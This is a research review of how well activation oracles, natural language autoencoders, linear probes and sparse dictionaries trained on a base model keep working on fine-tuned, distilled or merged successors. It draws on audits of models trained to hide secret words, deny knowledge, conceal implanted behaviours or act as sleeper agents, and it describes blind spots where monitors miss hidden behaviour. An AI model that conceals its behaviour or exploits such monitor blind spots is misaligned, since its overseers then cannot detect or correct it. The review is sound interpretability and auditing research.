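All the reported tests used unmerged models and left out the hint, so the results don't show how well the adapter reads a merged model, or whether it would mention a second behaviour without a hint that there may be one.

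The AuditBench models each have two LoRAs, so they are a partial test of stacked changes. But their makers trained the second LoRA to hide the behaviour added by the first, whereas a typical merge combines fine-tunes made independently.

A direct experiment could use model organisms kept out of the adapter's training. The researchers would choose groups of three with different behaviours and attach the same unchanged adapter to several versions of each group:

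- each organism at full strength;
- each organism alone at one-third strength;
- the average of all three;
- the sum of all three;
- the unmodified source checkpoint, to count false reports.

They would also measure how often each version showed each behaviour, so that the adapter would not be marked wrong for failing to report a behaviour that was absent. If the adapter failed on single organisms at one-third strength, dilution would be enough to explain a failure on the average. If it succeeded there but failed on the average, the other changes would be the cause. A new adapter trained on other merges, without the hint, would show whether the old one was stale or merges were harder to read. To test old activation readers and probes, they would run the same texts through the parents and the merge, and fit a new probe on the merge for comparison.

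## Activation readers trained on the original model and used on its fine-tunes

Several groups have tested activation readers trained on the original model on its ordinary fine-tunes, but nobody has tested them on merged models. The tests cover activation oracles and natural language autoencoders, mostly on models trained to keep a secret.

### How an activation oracle works

An activation oracle is a copy of the source checkpoint with a LoRA adapter trained to answer questions about activations. An audit with the oracles of Karvonen and colleagues has three steps.

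1. The auditor runs the audited model on a prompt and records its residual-stream vectors at one layer, usually halfway through the model.
2. The auditor writes a second prompt for the oracle. It contains the layer number, one placeholder token for each recorded vector, and a question such as "What is the secret word in this text?"
3. While the oracle processes this prompt, the software adds each recorded vector to the oracle's own activation at the matching placeholder, just after the second layer. The oracle then writes its answer.

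If *h* is the oracle's own activation at a placeholder and *v* is the recorded vector, the new activation is

*h* + ‖*h*‖ · *v*/‖*v*‖

The bars stand for length, so the added vector is always as long as *h*. If further training doubled the length of every activation without changing its direction, a probe's scores would change but the oracle's input would not. A change in direction would still change the oracle's input.

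Karvonen and colleagues trained each oracle on about a million examples. In 600,000 of them, the oracle had to predict the words before or after the recorded positions. Another 336,000 were yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a review was positive, and 64,000 were about instructions the model had received. All the activations came from the original model, and each oracle was then used on fine-tunes without further training.

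Others have since used the method on fine-tunes. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes asking an oracle whether a fine-tuned model believes it is in evaluation or deployment. The researchers ask with the options in both orders, in case the oracle favours the last one, and compare the scores it gives to the two words.

### Finding secrets in fine-tuned models

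Karvonen and colleagues tested the oracles on three kinds of secret. Twenty "Taboo" versions of Gemma-2-9B each give hints about a secret word without stating it. The oracle named the word in 21% of cases, compared with 4% for the best earlier tool that examines a model's internals. Other Gemma models had learned to answer as if the user were a man, or as if the user were a woman, and to deny knowing the user's gender. The oracle identified the gender in 97% of cases, better than any earlier tool of that kind, while guessing would be right 50% of the time. A version of Llama 3.3 70B follows an encoded instruction in its prompt without revealing it. The oracle recovered the instruction in 59% of cases, compared with 52% for the best earlier tool.

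Ordinary chat made up 90% of the training data for the Taboo and gender models. This makes the test harder, because it weakens the constant trace that narrow fine-tuning leaves. On one of the three tasks, the oracle did worse than a simpler method, which was to have the model continue a message that began with words like "The secret is".

The oracle's performance also depends on which tokens its input vectors come from. On Taboo, it did noticeably better with the single vector from the token that opens the assistant's reply than with vectors from the whole prompt. For the other secrets, the whole prompt worked better. An auditor who doesn't know the secret can't tell in advance which choice is best.

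A fourth test used six models fine-tuned to give harmful advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, with ordinary chat making up half of the training data. The oracle received the difference between the fine-tuned and original models' activations on the same text, a kind of input it had never seen in training. An AI agent read the oracle's descriptions and guessed what the fine-tuning had been about. The agent averaged 2 points out of 5, the same as when it used an existing tool for comparing activations and slightly more than when it used neither. A score of 2 means that the agent identified the subject but did not recognize that the advice was harmful. Only one of the six models behaved badly outside its own subject, so a higher score may have been impossible for the others.

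These results show that an oracle trained on the original model can find things in a fine-tune that the original model never contained. Karvonen and colleagues didn't train new oracles on the fine-tunes for comparison, so it's unclear whether those would have done better, for example on Taboo.

How well an activation reader identifies a fine-tune's behaviour can depend heavily on how the model acquired it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) gave small OLMo and Gemma models one of three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They used seven training methods and adjusted each so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Activation oracles still identified the quirk far more often in some models than in others. Quirks were among the hardest to identify when the researchers had added them to OLMo's original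 preference training and when a model had learned them by distillation.

The altered preference training is closer to a developer's real update than the usual short fine-tune, so success on Taboo models may not predict success on new releases well. An outdated oracle is probably not the main reason for the weaker results, though, because tools that need no training, including one that translates activation differences directly into words, often did worse on the same models. The traces of the quirk were probably weaker or harder to read.

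### Natural language autoencoders

A natural language autoencoder doesn't need a question. It consists of a verbalizer, which turns an activation into a short paragraph, and a reconstructor, which turns the paragraph back into a vector. Both start as copies of the audited model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first train them on summaries of ordinary texts, because an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense, and then continue with reinforcement learning. If *h* is an activation, *z* a paragraph the verbalizer writes about it, and *R*(*z*) the reconstructor's output, the verbalizer's reward is

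−‖*h* − *R*(*z*)‖²

The reconstructor learns to reduce the same error, so the verbalizer gets a higher reward for writing whatever helps the reconstructor recover the activation. Nobody has to label what the activation means. A penalty for departing too far from the verbalizer's earlier style helps keep the paragraphs readable.

The usual measure of quality is the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the ratio of the average error to the average squared distance of activations from their mean. A reconstructor that always gave the mean would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. The autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues score 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training.

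Even on the original model, the paragraphs a verbalizer writes contain false details. For a text about a royal dynasty, it might name a king the text never mentions. The general theme is usually right, and claims that recur at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true.

Torrielli and colleagues used published verbalizers for four models, from Qwen2.5-7B to Llama 3.3 70B, on fine-tunes of those models. They made three Taboo versions of each model, with the secret words "moon", "ship" and "snow", and had each model's unchanged verbalizer describe every token position. The verbalizers named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions across the twelve fine-tunes.

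That rate is high enough to be useful, since an auditor can read many positions, but reading every one is slow because each paragraph takes about 130 tokens to generate. Torrielli and colleagues therefore trained a simple ranking rule that used only a token's place in the conversation, such as whether it belonged to the user's message or to the markers around it. An auditor who read only the 5% of positions chosen by this rule found at least one relevant paragraph 96% as often as one who read them all, compared with 59% for positions chosen at random. The researchers trained the rule on labelled Taboo transcripts, so an auditor looking for something else would need other labels. The grader also knew the secret word, whereas an auditor would have to notice it among everything else in the paragraphs.

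### How much reconstruction suffers on a fine-tune

*Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the same four autoencoders reconstruct a fine-tune's activations in general, which is a broader test than naming one word. It used 20 Taboo versions of each model, with ten neutral prompts and ten that elicited the secret-keeping behaviour.

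They also measured "activation shift", or how far fine-tuning had moved the activations. This is the average squared distance between the original and fine-tuned models' activations for the same text, after scaling both to the same length, divided by the variance of the original model's activations on neutral prompts. A shift of 1 means that fine-tuning moved activations about as far as those for neutral prompts typically differ from one another. The table shows the median shift and the average change in the fraction of variance explained.

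| Model | Shift, neutral prompts | Shift, secret-keeping prompts | Change in quality, neutral | Change in quality, secret-keeping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.09 | 0.30 | +0.09 | +0.10 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.10 | 0.26 | +0.05 | −0.02 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.10 | 0.52 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.18 | 0.72 | −0.08 | −0.31 |

Fine-tuning moved activations three to five times as far on prompts about the trained behaviour as on neutral ones. An auditor who tests an old reader only on neutral text could therefore conclude that it still works, even though it may have become less accurate on prompts about the trained behaviour, where accuracy matters most.

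Reconstruction quality fell most for Llama, the largest model. Its activations shifted the most, and its quality also fell more than the other models' did for the same amount of shift. But its autoencoder had started from a higher level, and it still reconstructed activations from the fine-tunes about as well as Qwen's autoencoder reconstructed those from the original Qwen model.

Qwen's improvement is odd, since fine-tuning should not improve a reader trained on the original model. A possible explanation is that the fine-tunes' activations varied less than the original's. The researchers divided every error by the original model's variance, so less varied activations would be easier to reconstruct and would raise the score, even if the paragraphs had become no more accurate.

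Good reconstruction also does not guarantee that a verbalizer's output will include the secret. In tests by Torrielli and colleagues, Llama had the lowest share of positions with relevant paragraphs, at 16%. Qwen had the next lowest, at 21%, below both Gemma models, even though its reconstruction had improved. A secret word may account for only a small part of an activation, so a paragraph that omits it can still score well on reconstruction.

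Blasi Núñez and colleagues also tested the autoencoder on two other Qwen fine-tunes. A short round of preference training for a more human tone caused no significant change. The autoencoder became unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had gone through continued pretraining on more than 5.5 trillion tokens, mostly code, followed by new instruction training. Qwen2.5-Coder and the model the autoencoder was trained on descend separately from the Qwen2.5 base model, so one is not strictly a successor of the other, but this is the closest of these cases to a full new round of training by a developer.

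In a final comparison, an AI agent had to work out what three Qwen2.5-7B models had learned from harmful training, using a reader's descriptions of the differences in their activations. The agent averaged 2.67 points out of 5 with the autoencoder, 3.18 with an activation oracle and 3.55 with an existing tool that needs no training. An agent that could only ask the models up to five questions scored 1.80. The autoencoder's paragraphs tend to open with the type of text, such as a blog article, and the agent often mistook this for the main finding.

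### Is the reader only rewriting nearby text?

A common objection to activation readers is that they may just recover the text the model is processing and comment on it, a fault known as text inversion. An auditor who already has the transcript would learn nothing from such a reader. The objection is plausible because oracles and autoencoders both learn partly from tasks where recovering nearby text works well.

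Torrielli and colleagues tested for this by giving the three Taboo versions of each model the same prompts, none of which contained a secret word. At positions where the text was identical, the verbalizer produced the correct version's word 12% to 25% of the time and another version's word at most 2.8% of the time. For example, at one token of one prompt, the paragraphs for Gemma-3-12B mentioned a "celestial body" for the moon version, "the opposite of a boat" for the ship version, and winter weather for the snow version. Since only the weights differed, text inversion can't explain the different readings.

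To test the oracles, Karvonen and colleagues fine-tuned models on facts about 100 invented people. They then gave the models only a sentence with a person's name and asked the oracles for details such as the person's favourite food. On the open models, the oracles were about 14% accurate, compared with 5% for an untrained oracle. This is evidence that the oracles can read some information that isn't in the text, but not that they can do so reliably. The fine-tuned models answered more than 80% of such questions correctly, but barely beat chance when the same questions were in yes-or-no form, so they may not have encoded the facts in a way that is easy to read.

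*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) recommends a further control, a copy of the oracle trained on the same tasks but given the earlier text instead of the activations. If this copy does as well as the oracle, the activations add nothing for monitoring the original model. The oracle could still be useful for a fine-tune, however, because a copy of the original model can't infer from the text what only the fine-tune has learned.

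A reader can also produce the right word by coincidence. When Blasi Núñez and colleagues had verbalizers describe activation differences, "book" came up often for every Taboo model, and "song" did too, to a lesser extent. Some of the correct answers for the models that were hiding those words were therefore probably luck. An auditor can check for this by running the same reader on the original model and on unrelated fine-tunes.

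### Retraining the oracle on the fine-tune

Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that replacing a reader that has lost accuracy with one trained on the fine-tuned model's activations can make matters worse. They fine-tuned copies of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words: "leaf", "moon", "wave", "flag" or "book". They then trained one oracle on the original model's activations and others on the fine-tunes' activations, but otherwise trained them the same way.

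The clearest results came from models that gave helpful hints and were fine-tuned on data with no ordinary chat. The table shows how often each oracle named the exact word, averaged over the five words. The second oracle comes from a fine-tune that hides a different word, and the third from one that hides the same word as the audited model.

| What the audited model was doing | Oracle from the original model | Oracle from a fine-tune with another word | Oracle from a fine-tune with the same word |
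|---|---|---|---|
| Giving a hint | 94% | 71% | 35% |
| Responding to a demand for the word | 74% | 50% | 18% |
| Thinking about the word without revealing it | 82% | 51% | 18% |
| Giving a fixed neutral reply | 68% | 4% | 0% |
| Answering an unrelated question | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The oracle trained on the original model did best in every setting where any oracle succeeded. When the models gave hints, oracles trained on a fine-tune with a different word scored 23 percentage points lower, and those trained on a fine-tune with the same word scored another 36 points lower. So training on a fine-tune made oracles somewhat worse in general and especially bad at finding that fine-tune's word. The ranking was the same for all five words.

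The hint may help an oracle, which could recover the text and guess "moon" from a good clue. The fixed neutral reply removes this help, because every model gives the same short phrases, such as "I understand". With these replies, the old oracle still named the word 68% of the time, which is also evidence against text inversion.

The blind spot probably comes from the training examples. Every activation from the leaf model may carry some trace of "leaf", but the training questions are about surrounding words, sentiment and instructions, and their answers don't depend on the secret. Relying on the trace would lead to wrong answers, so the oracle learns to ignore it. Self-report adapters showed a similar effect with older habits shared by all the models they were trained on. Bersia and Gaintseva did not vary the oracle's training tasks, so this explanation still needs a direct test.

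### The word is present but missing from the answer

A retrained oracle could fail because it no longer extracts the word from the activations, or because it extracts the word but doesn't write it. Bersia and Gaintseva looked inside the oracles to find out which.

They first fitted linear probes to the oracles' own activations at a late layer, to tell which of the five words the audited model was hiding. With models giving hints, the probes were right about 93% of the time for the retrained oracles and 94% for the original one, against 20% by chance. Even if every error had been on the oracle's own word, the probe would still have identified that word about two times in three. However, they trained and tested the probes on activations from the same fine-tuned models, so the probes may have learned to recognise a particular model rather than the word it hides.

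The researchers also translated the oracle's activations at that layer into a ranking of about 152,000 possible tokens. In the original oracle, the hidden word had a median rank between first and third. In oracles trained on a fine-tune with the same word, its median rank fell to between 97th (for "book") and 8,788th (for "leaf"). The difference was small in early layers and grew toward the last ones, which suggests that the retrained oracle loses the word as it computes its answer.

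The strongest evidence that the retrained oracle still contained the information comes from an experiment in which Bersia and Gaintseva removed its LoRA update from six layers at a time. Removing the update from layers 18 to 23 raised the probability of all five hidden words, by factors of 1.5 to 3.0. The probability of "flag" rose from 0.25 to about 0.73, close to the original oracle's 0.76, but that of "leaf" only doubled, from 0.14 to 0.29, compared with 0.63 for the original oracle. Removing part of the update could hardly have restored information that the retrained oracle lacked.

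The oracle's confidence would give an auditor little warning of the problem. On the leaf model's hints, the leaf oracle gave its top answer an average probability of 0.86, slightly more than the original oracle did, but it gave "leaf" only 0.28. Retrained oracles that missed the word often still gave a wrong one high probability.

The blind spot also appears when the oracle reads other models. The researchers trained a model to hide both "leaf" and "moon" and had it give hints. The original oracle gave "leaf" a probability of 0.060 and "moon" 0.320. The leaf oracle gave them 0.011 and 0.239, drops of about four-fifths and a quarter. The moon oracle gave them 0.069 and 0.143, so only the probability of "moon" fell.

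### How far the result extends

The effect was much weaker when half of the fine-tuning data was ordinary chat. On hints, the original oracle named the word 78% of the time, compared with 73% for oracles from models with other words and 66% for oracles from models with the same word. An oracle is probably less likely to learn to ignore a secret that is less prominent in the activations. Most real updates contain far more varied data, so a blind spot for any one behaviour might be even smaller, unless the behaviour affects nearly everything the model does.

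The effect was also small for stricter models that had learned to refuse requests for the word. When these models were trained without ordinary chat, the three figures on hints were 44%, 39% and 37%. For "wave", the oracle from the same-word model even outscored the other oracles retrained on fine-tunes, 29% to 24%.

Five common nouns tested in one model with 8 billion weights are a narrow basis for a general rule. Results also varied between words, with the retrained oracle naming its own word on hints 47% of the time for "flag" but only 14% for "leaf". The design of the oracles may also matter. Bersia and Gaintseva describe adding the recorded vectors at layer 18 without matching their length, whereas Karvonen and colleagues add length-matched vectors near the start of the oracle.

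As with self-report adapters, a newly trained oracle is not a safe standard for judging an old one. Keeping the old oracle and asking both the same questions takes little effort and could reveal a blind spot.

Further training can help if it rewards the activation reader for reporting what has changed. Blasi Núñez and colleagues continued training two autoencoders on activation differences from six Taboo models, mixed with word analogies, and gave the verbalizer a bonus whenever it named the correct word. On seven Taboo models whose secret words were not in this training, Qwen's verbalizer named the secret word in 35.8% of paragraphs, up from 9.2%, and in most cases named the other models' words less than 2% of the time. Gemma-3-12B's verbalizer improved only from 5.9% to 10.0%, and it still failed to name words that it had almost never named before.

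## Linear probes carried across instruction tuning, distillation and reinforcement learning

When an activation oracle fails on a fine-tuned model, the cause could be the activations, the wording of the question, the tokens the auditor chose, or the model that graded the answer. A linear probe has fewer possible causes of failure because it applies one fixed formula to one vector. If its score for the same text changes after an update, the vector must have changed. Researchers have also tested old probes on models that developers released.

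However, a probe detects only the one property that the researcher chose in advance. A reader that writes text also has to select what is worth mentioning, and probe results don't show whether it would still do so after an update. In the oracles that Bersia and Gaintseva retrained, a probe could usually find a hidden word that the oracle no longer wrote.

### Harm probes on chat and reasoning models

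Tsatsos tested probe reuse on four base models, each with two successors. One successor is the developer's own chat model. The other is a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, fine-tuning the base model on 800,000 samples curated with its larger model, R1. He trained a probe on each base model to recognise harmful requests, then applied it to both successors at the same layer, leaving the probe and the activation scaling unchanged.

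The training prompts came from XSTest, a benchmark of 250 safe and 200 unsafe prompts. The safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. For example, one asks how to kill a Python process, while its unsafe counterpart asks how to kill a person. Tsatsos sorted the prompts into eight groups by type and always tested a probe on a group it had not seen in training. As an independent test, he had the probe separate 655 toxic requests from 1,319 that sound harmful but are benign, using prompts from another benchmark, OR-Bench.

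In the table, the change is the old probe's AUC on the successor minus its AUC on the base model. The fresh probe's lead, calculated from his AUCs, is the AUC of a probe trained on the successor minus the old probe's AUC, both measured on the successor.

| Base model | Successor | Rotation | Change, XSTest | Fresh probe's lead, XSTest | Change, OR-Bench | Fresh probe's lead, OR-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
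| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Distilled | 34.9° | −0.003 | 0.006 | −0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Chat | 33.6° | −0.006 | 0.027 | +0.016 | −0.028 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Distilled | 35.1° | −0.011 | 0.033 | +0.042 | 0.002 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Chat | 24.2° | +0.017 | 0.023 | +0.024 | 0.059 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Distilled | 31.2° | +0.003 | 0.020 | +0.011 | 0.011 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | Chat | 17.4° | +0.027 | 0.025 | +0.053 | 0.060 |
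| Qwen2.5-32B | Distilled | 30.5° | +0.010 | 0.016 | −0.015 | 0.022 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | Chat | 17.1° | +0.006 | 0.010 | +0.011 | 0.020 |

When the old probes were applied to the successor model, their scores changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench. The largest drop, 0.015, was well below the 0.05 that Duan counted as big, and most of the probes did slightly better on the successor than on the model they were trained on.

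The fresh probes still did better in 15 of the 16 comparisons. The successors were easier to probe than the base models, which made up for what the old probes missed. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) reports a similar pattern for the truth of statements. Probes trained on the post-trained versions of OLMo-3 made fewer errors than probes trained on the base model, whatever the number of training labels. An old probe's AUC can therefore stay steady while the probe falls further behind the best available one. On OR-Bench, the gap reached about 0.06 for two of the chat models.

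Small losses are also hard to rule out. The nominal 95% interval for the distilled mathematics model on XSTest extends to a loss of 0.045, and Tsatsos warns that his intervals are too narrow because the training groups overlap. Averages can hide losses on particular subjects. When he fixed one layer for each model family, the probe's AUC on the distilled Llama model fell by 0.125 for prompts about historical events and by 0.062 for prompts about privacy. He also gave the chat models prompts without their usual chat format, so the results don't cover the markers that surround a real user's message.

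### Why a large rotation did little harm

The rotation in the table is the angle between the two models' lines from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one. It predicted the change in AUC poorly. On XSTest, the four distilled models had rotations of 30 to 35 degrees and AUC changes between −0.011 and +0.010. The two smallest rotations, both about 17 degrees, came with gains of 0.027 and 0.006.

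On the distilled models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation that a fresh probe finds. The predicted range, which assumes that activations are spread equally in all directions, was 82% to 86%. The old probes probably did better because part of the rotation was at right angles to the probe's own direction. For the chat models, the prediction was too low in two families and too high in the other two, so an auditor cannot count on old probes doing better than predicted.

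Growth in the separation between classes also affects how well an old probe performs. For Qwen2.5-14B, converting the AUCs with the formula given earlier puts the two classes 1.80 standard deviations apart for the probe on the base model and 2.34 apart for a fresh probe on the chat model. On the chat model, the old probe reached 2.05, about 88% of the fresh probe's separation, and its AUC still rose from 0.899 to 0.926.

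Tsatsos also checked whether the safety direction rotates more than others. He built 38 control directions from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt begins with "How" or is longer than the median. Under distillation, the controls rotated about as much as the safety direction, and the direction for prompt length rotated more than it in every family. An auditor therefore shouldn't conclude from a 30-degree rotation that the update targeted the model's handling of harm. Scoring labelled prompts on the successor tests the probe much better than comparing directions.

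### What the harm probes were reading

A probe could transfer well because it responds to words, which any successor model must also represent. To test this, Tsatsos trained a classifier on short character sequences from the text alone. It reached an AUC of 0.728 on XSTest, where the base models' probes beat it by 0.15 to 0.20. On OR-Bench it reached 0.640, and the probes' margins over it were 0.11, 0.03, 0.06 and 0.20, in the order of the table. The uncertainty intervals overlap for Llama, which had the 0.03 margin.

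The probes also responded to how dangerous a request sounded. At their default threshold, the base models' probes flagged 29% to 42% of the benign OR-Bench prompts, but at most 3% of ordinary instructions. The good results on successors therefore partly reflect recognition of alarming language. They are weaker evidence that a probe for something the prompt doesn't mention, such as an intention to deceive, would stay valid after further training.

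There is also some evidence on hidden properties. Tsatsos cites work by MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) on "sleeper agents", models trained to behave harmfully only after a trigger. Directions that revealed the trigger generalised well between sleeper agents built from the same base model, even when their hidden goals differed, but not between different base models.

### Text positions and the answer position

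The token position from which a probe takes its activations can matter more than the kind of training the model had. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) compared six base models of 4 to 12 billion parameters with their final post-trained versions. Each prompt contained a German text followed by a question about whether a person or an AI had written it. He trained separate probes on activations from the text and from the last token of the prompt, where the model produces its answer. He then applied the probes trained on each version to the other.

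He uses the same measure as above, separation in standard deviations, and estimates it from the AUC. At the text positions, moving a probe reduced this separation by at most 0.15 on average at any depth. At the last position, the loss grew with depth and averaged 0.7 to 1.9 in the upper third of the network. For a probe that starts with a separation of 2.5 and an AUC of 0.96, a loss of 0.7 would lower the AUC to 0.90, and a loss of 1.9 would lower it to 0.66.

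The result for the text positions is less secure than it looks. Two of the three text collections were so easy that the probes often already scored the maximum, which makes a loss hard to detect. Short chat messages were a more informative test, and the largest loss for any model on them was 0.16. Laubrock also rescaled each model's activations using that model's own averages and spreads. This removes any uniform shift and some of the stretching, so a completely frozen probe could do worse than his figures suggest.

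At the last position, fresh probes also lost accuracy after post-training in four of the six model families, on at least one collection of texts. For Gemma 3 4B on textbook summaries, the loss was 0.90. Some of the information had therefore moved and also become harder for any linear probe to read.

Laubrock copied activations between the base and supervised fine-tuned versions of OLMo 2 and Apertus to find out which positions carried the change in the models' answers. From layer 14 of 32 onward, copying the activations at positions after the text transferred at least a large part of the difference in answers. Copying the activations of the text itself had no effect, except in the lower half of Apertus, where it transferred part of the difference.

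A probe or adapter that reads activations where the answer forms is therefore reading the part of the prompt that post-training changes most. Activations there depend on what the model is about to write, and developers use post-training to change what it writes. Reading activations at the text positions should be safer for questions about the input, such as whether a document contains instructions for making a weapon, but it is less useful for questions about the model's response. On the secret-word models of Karvonen and colleagues, the activation oracle did best when it read the token that opens the assistant's reply, so an auditor may have to use a position where the adapter must be checked again after every update.

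Self-report adapters have to use the answer position, because their report is an answer to a question. Laubrock's finding suggests that they could be affected more than methods that read the input text, although he tested only probes.

This may also help explain why Tsatsos found so little loss. His probes averaged the last eight tokens of a bare prompt with no separate question after it, which means much of their input came from the request itself.

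### Probes on models with implanted beliefs or harmful training

A probe for belief raises a different difficulty, because further training may change what the model believes. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B and Llama 3.3 70B on invented documents to give them four of the AuditBench behaviours. One method, direct training, continued from the post-trained model. The other, grafting, trained a LoRA adapter on the model from before post-training, then added the resulting weight change to the post-trained model. A second stage trained the models to conceal the behaviour.

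The researchers fitted probes on the unmodified post-trained model to detect whether factual statements were true, then reused them on the new versions. The table shows how well these probes separated statements about real things from those about fictional ones, averaged over the four behaviours.

| Version | Qwen3-14B, AUC | Llama 3.3 70B, AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Grafted, after the documents | 0.75 | 0.83 |
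| Trained directly, after the documents | 0.65 | 0.82 |
| Grafted, after concealment training | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Trained directly, after concealment training | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The method of installing the behaviour made a difference of 0.10 in AUC on Qwen but hardly mattered on Llama. The second stage raised Qwen's AUC again in both cases, so more training after the source checkpoint doesn't always make an old probe worse.

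But the probe may have read the model correctly despite the lower AUC. Nutter and colleagues scored it against the facts, and the directly trained Qwen models had become less reliable about those facts. When completing sentences about whether Harry Potter was real or fictional, these models gave "real" a probability of 55%, compared with 1% for the unmodified model. A probe that classified Harry Potter as real would be reading such a model correctly, but the AUC would count this as an error. An auditor of beliefs therefore needs a record of both what the successor model treats as true and what is true.

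Grafting also provides evidence about transferring LoRA adapters, since it moves one from a base model to a post-trained one. On Llama, the grafted adapter installed the intended beliefs at least as strongly as direct training did, scoring 97.8 against 94.8. It scored only 42.5 for showing the intended behaviour, against 74.6 for direct training, before concealment training closed most of the gap. An inspection adapter could likewise keep some of its abilities on a successor model and lose others.

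The drift in a model's activations during further training can itself be useful to an auditor. In *Trait-Space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) tried to detect when narrow harmful training, such as on bad financial advice, makes a model misbehave on unrelated questions. They extracted seven directions, including honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking, from four models before fine-tuning and kept them fixed. During fine-tuning, they ran 115 neutral prompts through each checkpoint and recorded how far its average activation had moved along each direction. A small statistical model then used these measurements to predict how often the checkpoint would misbehave.

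They calibrated this monitor on other fine-tuning runs of the same four models. On 468 checkpoints from held-out training sets, it missed 1.8% of the dangerous ones and flagged 2.0% of the safe ones, with an AUC of 0.989. The old directions evidently stayed meaningful during these short LoRA runs of 1,000 examples each. Harmless fine-tuning could also cause substantial drift, so the monitor had to use the pattern across all seven directions rather than the size of the drift. When the researchers trained all the weights instead of a LoRA, the drift reached its full size within ten steps and no longer indicated how far the misbehaviour had progressed. They say a change of training method may require recalibration.

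### Sparse dictionaries from a base model

A sparse autoencoder, or sparse dictionary, is somewhere between a probe and an activation reader. Researchers label each feature by looking at the texts that activate it. An auditor can use an old dictionary on a successor model only if it reconstructs the new activations well and the old labels remain correct.

A dictionary trained on a base model can reconstruct the chat model's activations almost as well as one trained on the chat model itself. Tsatsos reviews a 2024 test in which Kissane and colleagues replaced one layer's activations in a chat model with a dictionary's reconstruction and measured how much of the model's ability to predict the next word remained. On Mistral-7B, the base model's dictionary preserved 98.85% of that ability, and the chat model's dictionary preserved 99.01%. But on the first Gemma 2B, the base dictionary reconstructed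 the chat model's activations poorly.

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that fine-tuning keeps the base model's features but changes when they activate. According to Tsatsos, they found that base dictionaries reconstructed chat activations 7% to 8% worse in pairs of Gemma-2, Llama-3 and Qwen2.5 models. As a hypothetical example, if a feature labelled as a legal topic began to activate on harmful requests, the old label could mislead an auditor even if the dictionary reconstructed the activation well.

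In Chopra's experiment, the feature values changed far more than the raw activations, and the change began early. For a logical inference task, the cosine similarity between old and new feature values at layer 22 had fallen to 0.740 after 400 of the 2,000 training examples. Training on harmful requests had lowered it to 0.707 by the end. Chopra did not measure reconstruction the way Kissane and colleagues did, so both results could hold for the same model. An auditor who checks only reconstruction would miss this kind of change.

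### Which kind of training moves activations most

The stages of post-training can be studied separately in models with published checkpoints after each one. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) did this for Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, fitting a new probe at each stage to detect whether the model is being evaluated. The probes from the supervised, DPO and final reasoning versions had almost the same direction, with cosine similarities of at least 0.998, while the base model's probe had a clearly different direction. The table converts these cosines to angles and lists them with the angles from Tsatsos.

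| Training step | Property | Angle between old and new direction |
|---|---|---|
| Base to any post-trained stage, 7B | Being evaluated | about 44° |
| Base to any post-trained stage, 32B | Being evaluated | about 34° |
| Between supervised, DPO and final stages | Being evaluated | under 4° |
| Base to distilled model | Harmful requests | 31° to 35° |
| Base to chat model | Harmful requests | 17° to 34° |
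| Base to a model with reinforcement learning only | Harmful requests | under 3° |

The two studies measured different properties in different models, so only large differences between their results are informative. The results suggest that the first supervised stage changes the probe's direction far more than later stages do. Some of the angle measured for the base model could be noise if that model represents the property too weakly to give a reliable direction.

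Other studies also found that the main change came with supervised fine-tuning. In OLMo-2-7B, Ravulapalli and Chadha found that the accuracy of newly trained probes rose from 0.787 to 0.953 with supervised fine-tuning, then stayed level through DPO and reinforcement learning. Laubrock found that the models' answers about authorship mostly changed at the supervised stage and then held steady. For Olmo 3 7B, *harmfulness directions in olmo* reports that adding a direction from any post-trained checkpoint influenced the final chat model much more than adding one from late pretraining.

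A plausible explanation is that supervised fine-tuning turns a model that continues arbitrary text into one that answers questions in a chat, while the later stages start from a model that already does so and often penalise moving far from it. An auditor who has the choice would therefore probably do better to train a reader on the supervised checkpoint than on the base model. The evidence for this advice comes mainly from comparisons between fresh probes. Moving a frozen reader from the supervised checkpoint to each later stage would test the advice directly.

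But preference training doesn't always leave activations in place. In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues trained one model on the same reasoning data with six different objectives. Supervised training and two variants of it produced nearly the same weight change, with cosines of at least 0.97. DPO moved the weights in directions at right angles to that change, and a standard measure of similarity between activations collapsed. Among Laubrock's models, OLMo 3 Instruct was also an exception, since its judgments of short chats got worse only at the DPO stage. The effect of a preference stage on a reader probably depends on the data and settings as well as the method.

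Information about preferences seems to survive preference training. *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation* (2026) trained separate probes on pretrained and preference-trained models to predict which of two answers people prefer. In most cases, their accuracy differed by less than three percentage points. Since each model had its own probe, this doesn't show whether a probe trained on the pretrained model would still work after preference training.

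### How far the evidence on RLHF goes

The smallest angles in the table come from models trained with reinforcement learning and no supervised stage, but this training barely changed the models. Tsatsos used public checkpoints that other researchers had trained from the same base models. For each prompt, the average cosine similarity between activations before and after this training was at least 0.9998, compared with 0.79 to 0.96 for the distilled models. The old probe's AUC changed by at most 0.002. He left these checkpoints out of his main results because they had changed too little to test whether a probe stays valid when a model changes.

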